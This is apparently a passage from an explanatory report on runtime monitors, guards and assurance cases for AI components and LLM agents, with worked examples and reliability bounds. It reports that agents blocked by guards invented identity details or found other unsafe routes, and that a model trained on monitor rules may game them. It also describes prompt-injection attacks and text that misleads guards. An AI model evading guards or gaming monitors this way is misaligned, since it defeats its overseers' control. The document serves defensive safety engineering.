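The model proposes a program that remembers the first number, reads the others one by one, and replaces the remembered number whenever it finds a larger one. The model also supplies an invariant, a statement that should stay true throughout. Here, the invariant is that the remembered number is the largest read so far. A verification tool then checks three things.

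- **Start:** After the first number, the remembered number is the only one read, so the invariant is true.
- **Each step:** Suppose the invariant is true and the program reads another number. If the new number is larger than the remembered one, it is larger than all the earlier ones too, and the program now remembers it. If it isn't, the remembered number is still the largest. The invariant stays true either way.
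- **End:** Once the program has read the whole list, the invariant says the same as the specification.

These checks cover every possible list. Nobody has to trust the invariant, because a wrong one can make the check fail but can't make a wrong program pass. If the model's program had started by remembering 0, the first check would have failed, and the tool could have given the list −3, −5 as a counterexample, since the program would return 0 for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which the model receives the tool's error report and tries again until its output passes.

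The opaque AI component has produced a program that engineers can verify completely before they use it. They need to check it only once, and the AI plays no part when the program runs.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86% of a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points above the previous best. The verifier rejects what it can't prove, so failed attempts take time but don't reduce safety.

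The specification is still a weak point. If the engineers had forgotten the first condition, a program that ignored minus signs and added up all the numbers would have passed, even though it returns 5 for the list 2, 3. The risk is greater when a language model also writes the specification. On the planning benchmark where few translations from English kept their meaning, 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, were well formed. A tool that checked only form would therefore have accepted most of the wrong ones.

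The tools also cannot analyse some designs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator may be unable to handle. For some other outputs, such as a strategy for a real-world conflict, no reliable method of analysis exists.

An explanation can sometimes make a decision checkable. A system that refuses a loan might add that it would have approved the application if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A conventional program can compare this statement with the lender's policy and reject the decision if the two conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby urge caution because such explanations can be manipulated.

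### From tool calls to a trace

An agent's actions are harder to check than a finished program, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. The guard therefore needs a trace. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each tool call as

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i),

where n is the name of the tool, a its arguments, r the result it returned and i the position in the run. The trace can reveal differences that the final answer hides. Two agents might give the same correct answer about a piece of software, although one searched the files and the other answered from memory.

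Rules about the trace become monitors in the way described earlier for file deletions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of a refund policy that requires approval first and limits the amount. Suppose the shop also requires a receipt after every refund:

| Event | Approval rule | Receipt rule |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves up to €40 for order 18 | nothing to check | nothing pending |
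| The agent asks to refund €60 for order 18 | violated, so the guard blocks the call | nothing pending |
| The agent asks to refund €40 for order 18 | satisfied, so the guard allows the call | receipt pending |
| The run ends | nothing to check | violated |

The guard can enforce the approval rule before each refund, but it can report the missing receipt only after the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez's system also checks rules like the receipt rule only at the end. A better rule would forbid the agent to close a case before sending the receipt, because the guard can check that rule when the agent tries to close the case.

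Xiao and colleagues build their rules from simple tests that involve no AI, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether a total is below a limit. They also separate what the agent must do from what it may assume. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, but it may assume that the policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the trace shows that this assumption was false, the monitor reports the failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

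According to Ferrando, a guard can prevent violations, not just report them, if four conditions hold. Every action with an effect must pass through a point where the guard can hold it. The guard must judge each request against what has actually been completed, and it must reject every request that would break a rule. If the guard rejects a request or breaks down, the action must not go ahead.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent may refund at most €100 a day and requests two €60 refunds at once. If the guard checks both requests before either refund is complete, each appears to be within the limit, and the shop pays out €120. The first condition fails if the agent can reach a tool that isn't connected to the guard, or if it passes the work to another company's agent. In that case, the guard can read the other agent's progress reports but can't stop its actions.

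When all four conditions hold, the argument requires no assumptions about the language model. If engineers have also assured the guard itself, the agent has the same kind of assurance as the geofenced aircraft, but only against violations of written rules.

### Rules, scores and predictions

Three systems use the trace in different ways. In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to run a command, a rule might require the guard to block it if it would delete files outside the project folder. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and eliminated all hazardous actions in tests with embodied agents, such as robots. Each rule took milliseconds to check. Dantas and colleagues also class the study among those that used selected benchmarks, covered few areas and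 had no independent replication.

AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, has temporal rules about the whole run and can also give a score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules).

An agent scores 0.8 if the rules it breaks have a combined weight of 2 out of a total of 10. In a test of the system, seven language models were given procedures that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had meaningless names and did simple arithmetic, so the models couldn't succeed by already knowing the answers.

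In one setting, the guard blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. The warnings could therefore help an agent comply, but the guard couldn't stop it from breaking a rule. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, most of all for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. In a stricter setting, the guard ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four of the models, because they had no chance to recover.

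Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model. On procedures it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. But a model trained on the monitor's rules may learn to satisfy them even where they don't match what people wanted.

ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another, and calculates the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe one. Suppose a household robot has switched on a stove. The recordings show that it switches the stove off in 80% of cases and leaves the kitchen in the other 20%. Once it has left, it returns half of the time, and otherwise a fire hazard develops. Let k be the chance of a fire hazard while the robot is in the kitchen, and l the chance after it has left. Then

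k = 0.2 × l and l = 0.5 × k + 0.5,

which gives k ≈ 0.11 and l ≈ 0.56. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the guard would act when the robot left the room, before any hazard existed.

Dantas and colleagues report that in driving tests, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, so about a third remained. Its estimates hold only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings, which it may not do with a new version of the language model.

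| | AgentSpec | AgentLTL | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers supply | rules with a trigger, a condition and a response | temporal rules about the run | recorded runs and a definition of "unsafe" |
| What the guard examines | mainly the next action and its context | the next call and all earlier ones | the present situation and its estimated risk |
| When it acts | before the action | before the call, or after the run for some rules | when the risk passes a threshold |
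| What else must be true | the rules cover the hazard | the rules cover the hazard and the trace is complete | the agent behaves as it did in the recordings |

### What happens after a refusal

An aircraft's fallback brings it to a safe state and keeps it there, but an agent usually tries something else when a guard refuses a tool call. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions. Guards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of the tasks ended both safely and correctly. After their first attempt failed, agents invented identity details or found other unsafe routes.

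This result comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication. But it shows that the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety, because an agent that keeps trying gives the guard more chances to miss an unsafe action.

Another system, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only refusing it. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the measure of useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%. Xiao and colleagues note that the method has to control the model while it generates each word. A company that rents a model through an ordinary interface may therefore be unable to use Agent-C.

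### What five general rules caught

Most of these systems need rules for a particular application. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked how well a few general rules would work. They replayed other researchers' published recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program for temporal logic, and did not run any agents themselves.

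Each of their five rules requires an approval before a certain type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending information to others
- changing settings or operating a device

One collection of recordings, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. The other, AgentDojo, contains attacks in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Kekatos and colleagues focused on AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, in which 1,931 of 6,680 attacks succeeded. They also replayed 123 runs without an attack.

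| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | no ordinary runs available |
| AgentDojo, all four areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Two other monitoring programs flagged the same number of STAC attacks, 347. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. In banking, the rules flagged nearly every successful attack, but also most of the legitimate work. In travel, they disturbed few users but missed five out of six attacks. There were also so few ordinary runs that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%, rather than the measured 29.3%. The share of successful attacks that the rules flagged ranged from 48% to 92% across 22 models.

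The figures also depend on how the monitor recognises each type of action. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords in tool names, so a tool with "delete" in its name counted as a deletion. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected keywords exactly matched the researchers' hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

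An alarm is more useful if it comes before the harm:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an alarm came early in AgentDojo, it typically came one call before the harmful one. The user's own task, rather than the attack, may have triggered some of these early alarms, since the same rules flag many runs without an attack. The low figure for early alarms in STAC is less worrying because a guard that checks every call before it runs can still block the harmful one. But nobody tested such blocking here. The agents in the recordings could not react to a refusal, whereas the study on customer transactions suggests that real agents would.

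### Approvals that nobody recorded

The 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contain no approvals, so the temporal logic rules could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones as intended. Every payment counted as unapproved, and the rule about money flagged them all. A simple list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts, so the results provide little evidence about the value of temporal logic.

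The approvals are missing because of how the tests work. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so the agent has nobody to ask for approval. STAC has longer conversations, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks. Kekatos and colleagues compared these recordings with τ-bench, a collection of customer service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. There the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Tests can therefore include approvals, and their designers could fix the gap. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

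None of the attack recordings has real timestamps either. A monitor can't apply a rule that consent expires after 24 hours if the recording gives only the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate such a rule. MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve facts about each event, including the time, any approval that covers it, and the state of the system before and after.

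Where the recordings did contain enough history, a better rule helped. Take two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, it pays a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the second, it pays an account that appears only in an attacker's email. The calls have the same names in the same order, but the following rule separates them:

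for every payee p: always ( transfer(p) → once known(p) ).

This rule flagged 6 of 25 ordinary banking runs, compared with 11 of 25 under the general rule about money. It still flagged 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. Similar rules for email recipients gave a smaller improvement. A monitor is reliable only if the record it reads is reliable, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend treating an account as known only if it came from a lookup that the agent actually made.

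### When a rule depends on what a text means

Some harmful runs contain no suspicious action. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than chance. In most of the unsafe records, the harm comes from words, such as bad advice, false information or a breach of privacy.

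Other violations combine words with actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. The official cargo field still contains only the word "cargo", but a free-text note mentions ammunition. An aircraft that carries ammunition must not display the medical marking. No single step reveals the violation, so the paper's guard combines separate monitors for locations, the order of events and the meaning of texts.

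In their simulations, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them let many attacks through. The monitor for meaning is the weakest of the three. A note could mention ammunition only to say that the crew had removed it, or could describe ammunition in words that the monitor doesn't recognise. The designers therefore let a monitor report an inconclusive result, so that a guess can't count as a definite violation.

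General-purpose chatbots often don't even have a rule for a monitor to check. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers in *Beyond Component Testing* and observed that goals such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately" are incomplete and depend on context. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text. The user may be a student who wants to hide plagiarism or somebody writing in a foreign language. The request and the answer could be identical, so a guard that reads only the conversation can't judge both cases correctly.

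Developers have tried to fill the gap with general principles. One principle Anthropic published for its model Claude is to choose the response that best respects everyone's privacy, family and reputation, among other things. To enforce this, a guard would have to determine whom a response affects and what they would regard as private. Principles can also conflict, and people disagree about which should come first. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards built on general constraints can't provide automated protection or assurance for general-purpose AI. They think such constraints could still help people who add controls for a specific application, where more of the context is known.

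Narrower checks on text are possible. Elkoussy and Perez test whether an answer is grounded, meaning that every name, file path and number in it appears in the results of the agent's tool calls:

for every item e in the answer: e appears in some tool result.

This check catches an agent that invents a file name, and it does not require understanding the text. But it also accepts some dangerous answers. If a medical record says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the answer "give the patient penicillin" passes because the word "penicillin" is in the record. The record may also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, can add phrases that nobody said, which can produce mistakes in medical records such as incorrect lists of prescribed drugs. A grounding check against such a transcript would accept an invented drug.

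### Language models as guards

Developers often use a second language model to check the first, since only a language model can interpret free text reasonably well. Dantas and colleagues describe a system in which one model plans household tasks and revises its plans after a second model criticises them. At best, the critic found 90% of the errors and raised no false alarms. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a detector for manipulated inputs, a check of the agent's reasoning and a conventional scan of the code the agent writes. It reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%.

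That is a large improvement, but about one attack in 57 still succeeded, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance of success, an attacker who made 40 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The real chance could be higher or lower, because attackers learn from their failures and developers learn from the attacks.

A model used as a guard has the same problem as learned perception in a car, since nobody can show that it will recognise every case that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system with three language models, one of which checks the others' work, and see no basis for assurance beyond the diversity of the models. Language models often learn from similar text, so they may share mistakes. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify the plan when asked to criticise it. Planted text that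 misleads the agent might also mislead its guard if the guard reads the same material.

A language model used as a monitor can also give different verdicts on the same trace, so an engineer investigating an accident may be unable to reproduce the verdict that allowed it. When Elkoussy and Perez used a language model to judge whether answers had support in the trace, they asked it five times about each answer and combined the replies. Xiao and colleagues report that their conventional monitor performed about as well as guards based on language models and classifiers on four benchmarks, always gave the same verdict on the same trace, and was much faster. There is little reason, then, to use a language model to enforce a rule that somebody can write. It is more useful as an extra layer for hazards that no written rule covers, and an assurance case should give it little credit.

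### People as guards

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions. That person may know things that aren't in the trace, for example that the company has just changed its bank. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely (automation bias).

People can also misunderstand a situation when all the information is in front of them. In January 1989, the left engine of a Boeing 737 began to fail on a British Midland flight, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots were used to older versions of the aircraft, in which cabin smoke would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments showed that the left engine was at fault, but the pilots kept to their first explanation. The left engine then failed completely, and the plane crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 people. Bloomfield and Rushby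 conclude that an AI assistant would have to recognise the person's mistaken belief and point out the evidence against it.

The accident shows that displaying the right information isn't enough, even for trained professionals with their own lives at stake. Somebody who approves an agent's requests all day has less reason to look closely. We can't estimate from one accident how often people will approve a harmful tool call.

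The number of requests can also affect how carefully people review them. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs a day, including one with a successful attack, and an employee reviews every run that the five general rules flag. At the rates that Kekatos and colleagues measured on AgentDojo, the employee would review about 290 ordinary runs a day and would see the attack on seven days out of ten. About one review in 420 would involve a real attack. After weeks of harmless requests, the employee could easily start approving them without reading them.

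Better rules reduce the number of requests, as the rule about known payees did. Kekatos and colleagues also propose that each approval apply to one exact payee and amount, and that a new payee always require explicit confirmation. Otherwise, an employee who approves "a payment to the supplier" could be authorising any sum to any account. The request should also show the call's actual arguments, because the agent's summary may leave out an important detail.

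Sometimes the approval step is missing. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval when checked with AgentProof, a tool that examines an agent's workflow before deployment. A conventional check can find this mistake, and a conventional guard can block any payment that lacks approval, but neither can ensure that the approver understood what they were approving.

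## How does checking in operation contribute to the assurance of the whole system?

A guard acts on one flight or payment at a time, but a regulator has to decide whether the system may enter service before any of them happen. Traditionally, the regulator examines the software, the surrounding system and all the supporting evidence in their final form. Rushby pointed out in *Runtime Certification* that many systems no longer fit this pattern, because engineers often settled the final configuration only when they loaded or started the software, and adaptive systems changed their own functions while running. He proposed moving part of the assurance work to these later stages and called this "runtime certification", a name he admitted was somewhat provocative.

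He did not want to replace the traditional methods. He thought they worked so well that accidents seldom happened in conditions the designers had anticipated, and attention had turned to unanticipated ones, such as flying an aircraft after major structural damage. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, makes a similar proposal for onboard systems that detect and prevent a loss of control. These systems must work in rare circumstances that nobody foresaw, without causing malfunctions the rest of the time.

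An AI component creates a similar problem for a different reason. Its weights may be final before it enters service, but a regulator can't tell what the component will do by examining them.

### Which part of the argument moves into operation

The multicopter with learned steering flies at up to 20 metres per second. Engineers can't prove before its first flight that the network always turns back in time, so they rely instead on the claim that the fallback always takes over while it can still stop the aircraft inside the fence. The guard makes this claim true on each flight by checking the distance to the fence and starting to brake at 65 metres.

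Runtime verification postpones only the check on the network's behaviour until operation. Engineers still have to show in advance that 65 metres is enough, that the guard's software is correct and that the brakes work. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the overall assurance case to contain separate subcases for the check and for the response to it, and an argument connecting them to the main system's case.

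For the multicopter, the top claim might be that the aircraft will leave its permitted volume no more often than a stated bound, and that the guard creates no new danger of comparable size. Four subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence from before use | Evidence from operation |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored property covers the hazard | hazard analysis, survey of the fence, braking calculation | any escape or near-escape without an alarm |
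| The monitor is correct | proof of its code, trials of the navigation unit | comparison with a second position instrument |
| The fallback works in time | flight tests of the delay and the braking | delay and braking measured at each intervention |
| The guard adds no unacceptable hazard | analysis of false alarms and of failures in the guard | number and consequences of unnecessary interventions |

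The assurance argument needs all four. If the monitor's map has the geofence in the wrong place, the aircraft can fly over a school even though the monitor and the fallback both work perfectly.

The assurance case also has to show that the network can't disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues describe how designers could accidentally lose the separation between the two. Software usually cleans up the sensor data before the neural network receives it, and designers may be tempted to give the monitor the same cleaned data. The monitor then depends on that software, so the software needs the same strict assurance as the monitor.

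This case requires little evidence about the network itself. Engineers need only estimate how often it will make the fallback necessary and show that it can't interfere with the guard.

### Replacing a prediction with a measurement

Runtime checks can also support a proof about conventional software. The distance proof for the first aircraft, which could only turn back from the wall, assumed that the wind never exceeds 10 metres per second. Suppose weather records show stronger wind in 1% of flying hours. The proof then doesn't apply during those hours, and nobody on the ground knows when they occur.

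Suppose the aircraft carries a wind gauge accurate to 1 metre per second, and lands whenever the gauge reads more than 6. At the last acceptable reading, the true wind is at most 7. The proof holds for the whole flight if the aircraft is always on the ground within a minute of that reading and the wind never rises by more than 3 metres per second in a minute.

The engineers still have assumptions, but these now concern a gauge and the wind's behaviour over one minute, which are easier to test than a forecast for the whole season. In Rushby's notation, a design meets its requirement if a list of assumptions holds. The check has turned one item on that list from a prediction into an observation, but it also means more days on the ground.

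Engineers can't measure every assumption and may not have written them all down, so Rushby suggests monitoring for unusual behaviour. During testing, engineers record regularities such as the order in which the program reaches certain points, or relations that always hold between variables. In operation, a monitor reports any departure from them. These regularities have to come from tests and not from an automatic analysis of the code, because the code may already contain a mistake, and the analysis would then treat faulty behaviour as normal.

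A departure may be a real error or only a case nobody tested. If an untested case is more likely, Rushby recommends logging the departure without intervening. Engineers can at least use the log to see where their tests were incomplete.

### A bound for two unequal channels

To turn the assurance case into a claim about failure rates, engineers have to combine what they know about the AI component with what they know about the guard. They can't just multiply the two failure rates, because two systems tend to fail on the same hard cases. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a way of combining them that avoids this problem.

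The starting point was the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. Its target was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

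Let p_A be the probability that the primary channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail. Assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
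3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If B had failed on this demand, that would suggest that the demand is hard and that A is more likely to fail on it too. But B's imperfection is a fact about its design, so it is not evidence that this demand is hard.

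Suppose A is an AI component that fails once in 1,000 demands, and B is a guard with a probability of one in 1,000 of being imperfect. The bound is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

To support a claim of one failure in a million demands by testing the whole system, engineers would need about three million representative demands without a failure. With a guard, they need about 3,000 such demands for the AI component, plus good reasons to believe that the guard has no faults. They can treat the AI component as a black box.

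### What the bound requires

The guard in this calculation includes its sensors, its fallback, and everything else needed to reach a safe state without the AI component. The guard is "perfect" if it never fails in a way that matters for safety. A program proved to meet its specification can still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby think that probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a simple channel with thorough formal verification. But they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers, and they use 10⁻² in their own example. If the guard fails even once in the final tests, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than for the AI component alone. The same applies to a guard that relies on learned perception, since nobody expects it to be faultless. *Modelling the probability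 of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The most troublesome condition is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. Assessors have beliefs about both, and these beliefs may be connected. If the AI component does badly in testing, the assessors may start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then they should trust the guard less as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for causes common to both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if such a cause exists:

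P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability of no less than 10⁻⁵ for failure from common causes, and Littlewood and Rushby use the same value. Adding it to the simple product of 10⁻⁶ gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the product alone. Cutting the guard's probability of imperfection from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ would lower the total only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because most of the remaining risk comes from what the two channels share, such as a misunderstood requirement.

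Littlewood and Rushby also report a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't need independent beliefs. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³, and 95% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 90% confident that the system fails less than once in a million demands. An assurance case has to deal with the remaining 10% doubt in some other way.

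A reactor's protection system waits for rare demands, whereas an aircraft's steering works all the time. For continuous operation, the corresponding bound is

failure rate ≤ M + F × p_B,

where F is the rate at which the AI component would cause a failure without the guard, and M is the failure rate of anything the two share, for example a position sensor. If the network would take the multicopter out of its volume once in 1,000 hours, p_B is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁷ an hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Littlewood and Rushby think that good design can make M very small, because a monitor that checks safety properties has little in common with the system it checks.

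False alarms need a separate claim because the guard alone causes them. If a false alarm could be disastrous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of a fault that causes one may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing can relax this requirement. If tests show that even an imperfect guard would raise a false alarm at most once in 1,000 hours, a 10⁻³ probability that the guard is imperfect gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10⁻⁶ an hour.

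### Why coverage dominates

The product bound is of little use if engineers already know that the monitored property misses some hazards. If it misses 1% of them, the guard is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound does not reflect the protection against the other 99%. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a property and the event it is meant to detect varies from one demand to another, so engineers should measure it as a reliability.

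A simple model keeps the parts separate:

harm rate = q[1 − c(1 − m)] + fh.

The values below are only illustrative.

- q = 10⁻³ an hour is the rate of hazardous situations that would cause harm if nothing intervened.
- c = 0.99 is the coverage, the share of these situations that the monitored property includes.
- m = 10⁻⁴ is the probability that the guard fails in a situation it covers.
- f = 10⁻² an hour is the rate of unnecessary interventions, including those that result from a deliberately cautious margin.
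- h = 10⁻⁵ is the probability that an unnecessary intervention causes harm.

The guard prevents harm only when the property covers the situation and the guard works, which has probability c(1 − m). The harm then comes from three places:

| Source of harm | Expression | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Situations outside the property | q(1 − c) | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Covered situations in which the guard fails | qcm | 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
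| Unnecessary interventions | fh | 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |

The guard reduces the rate of harm about a hundredfold, from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵ an hour. Situations that the property doesn't cover account for 98% of the remaining harm. A guard that never failed would lower the remaining rate by only 1%, whereas raising the coverage from 99% to 99.9% would lower it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, less than an eighth of its current value.

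Engineers who put all their effort into proving the monitor correct may therefore be working on the wrong part. But coverage is also the hardest number to establish. They would need about 300 randomly chosen hazardous situations, all of them covered, to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. If one such situation occurred every 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 300,000 hours. Even a flawless guard without false alarms would need coverage of 99.9999% to reach the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ an hour with the same q, and demonstrating that would take about three billion hours.

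Very high coverage therefore has to come from an argument about the hazard. An aircraft can't leave the geofenced volume without crossing its boundary, so checking the distance to the boundary covers every way of escaping. Nobody has a comparable argument for all the ways a car can hurt someone in a city.

Trying to avoid false alarms can also reduce coverage. The Airbus A340 whose engines stopped in 2005 had an independent monitor. According to Littlewood and Rushby, this computer measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but another computer discarded the warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data. One main computer still counted as working, so the system discarded the warning. The investigators recommended letting the monitor trigger the warning in every case.

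Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks. The distribution would have been wrong much earlier in the flight, and they think monitoring it would rarely cause a false alarm. In another case, an Airbus A300's displays went blank when a monitor reset a data bus. The monitor worked as designed, but a high roll rate is a poor sign of a faulty bus. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, and that the designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant bus.

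Rushby advises taking monitored properties from the assurance case for the whole system. Established aviation practice is already good at making software match its detailed requirements, so checking those requirements again in flight would catch few errors.

### Safety performance indicators

Engineers have to estimate coverage before a system is used. If an estimate is wrong, they want to find out before anybody is hurt. A safety performance indicator is a measured threshold, checked in operation, on a lesser claim that supports a critical one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the idea from Johansson and Koopman, give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim might be that the car keeps at least one metre away from them. If the car passes someone at 80 centimetres, it has hurt nobody, but something isn't working as intended.

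A guard would respond immediately to a violation of the critical claim, while an indicator normally leads to an investigation. Many violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet has too many, the design or the assurance case may be wrong.

Each time the guard intervenes on the multicopter, the engineers can measure how hard the fallback brakes. They assumed 4 metres per second squared. If it manages only 3.5 on a cold day, the aircraft may still stop well inside the fence, because most interventions don't begin at full speed straight towards the fence. But in the worst case the guard would need a margin of 72 metres instead of 65, so the engineers have found a fault in their assurance case without an accident.

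The number of interventions is another useful indicator. If the case allows one in 1,000 hours, a fleet that flies 10,000 hours should have about ten. If there are 25, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since at the allowed rate 25 or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. Perhaps a new version of the network flies closer to the fence, or operators have started using smaller fields. The guard may have worked every time, but it intervened two and a half times as often as the calculation assumed.

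Indicators of this kind give early warning of problems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that lagging indicators, which record outcomes, are also useful. They are essential for coverage, because a situation outside the monitored property raises no alarm, and engineers learn about it only from an accident, a near miss or a complaint.

Commercial aviation already works this way on a large scale. Airlines report incidents, investigators examine them, and the FAA orders corrections. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. The model rests on assumptions, and it may be harder to tell whether retraining has repaired a fault in an AI component.

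Indicators could also reveal slow changes. Fenn and colleagues warn of "practical drift", in which operators reduce safety margins a little at a time to improve performance, until the system is much riskier than the one regulators approved.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

An indicator is of little use unless someone connects it to the claim it concerns. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their work on autonomous vehicles, say that an assurance case should address whether the system will remain trustworthy as its surroundings, the threats to it and its own faults change. A document that engineers write once and never update can't do this.

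Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a case that software can partly update. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when the dose rate passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. Engineers attach machine-readable labels to the claims in its assurance case, and the process then runs roughly as follows:

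1. An assumption monitor checks whether, for example, the sensor data still behave as the design assumed. A confidence monitor tracks a score for a claim, which might have to stay above 0.95.
2. If the assumption fails or the score drops too low, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log.
3. Engineers trace which other claims depend on it and class each one as valid, invalid or uncertain.
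4. They decide which evidence to renew first, according to its cost and its importance for safety. A cheap proof can run again automatically, while a difficult one needs a person.
5. When the new evidence is in place, they close the claim and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

Reopening a claim takes much longer than triggering a guard and doesn't stop the robot, so the assurance case must also specify what the robot may do in the meantime.

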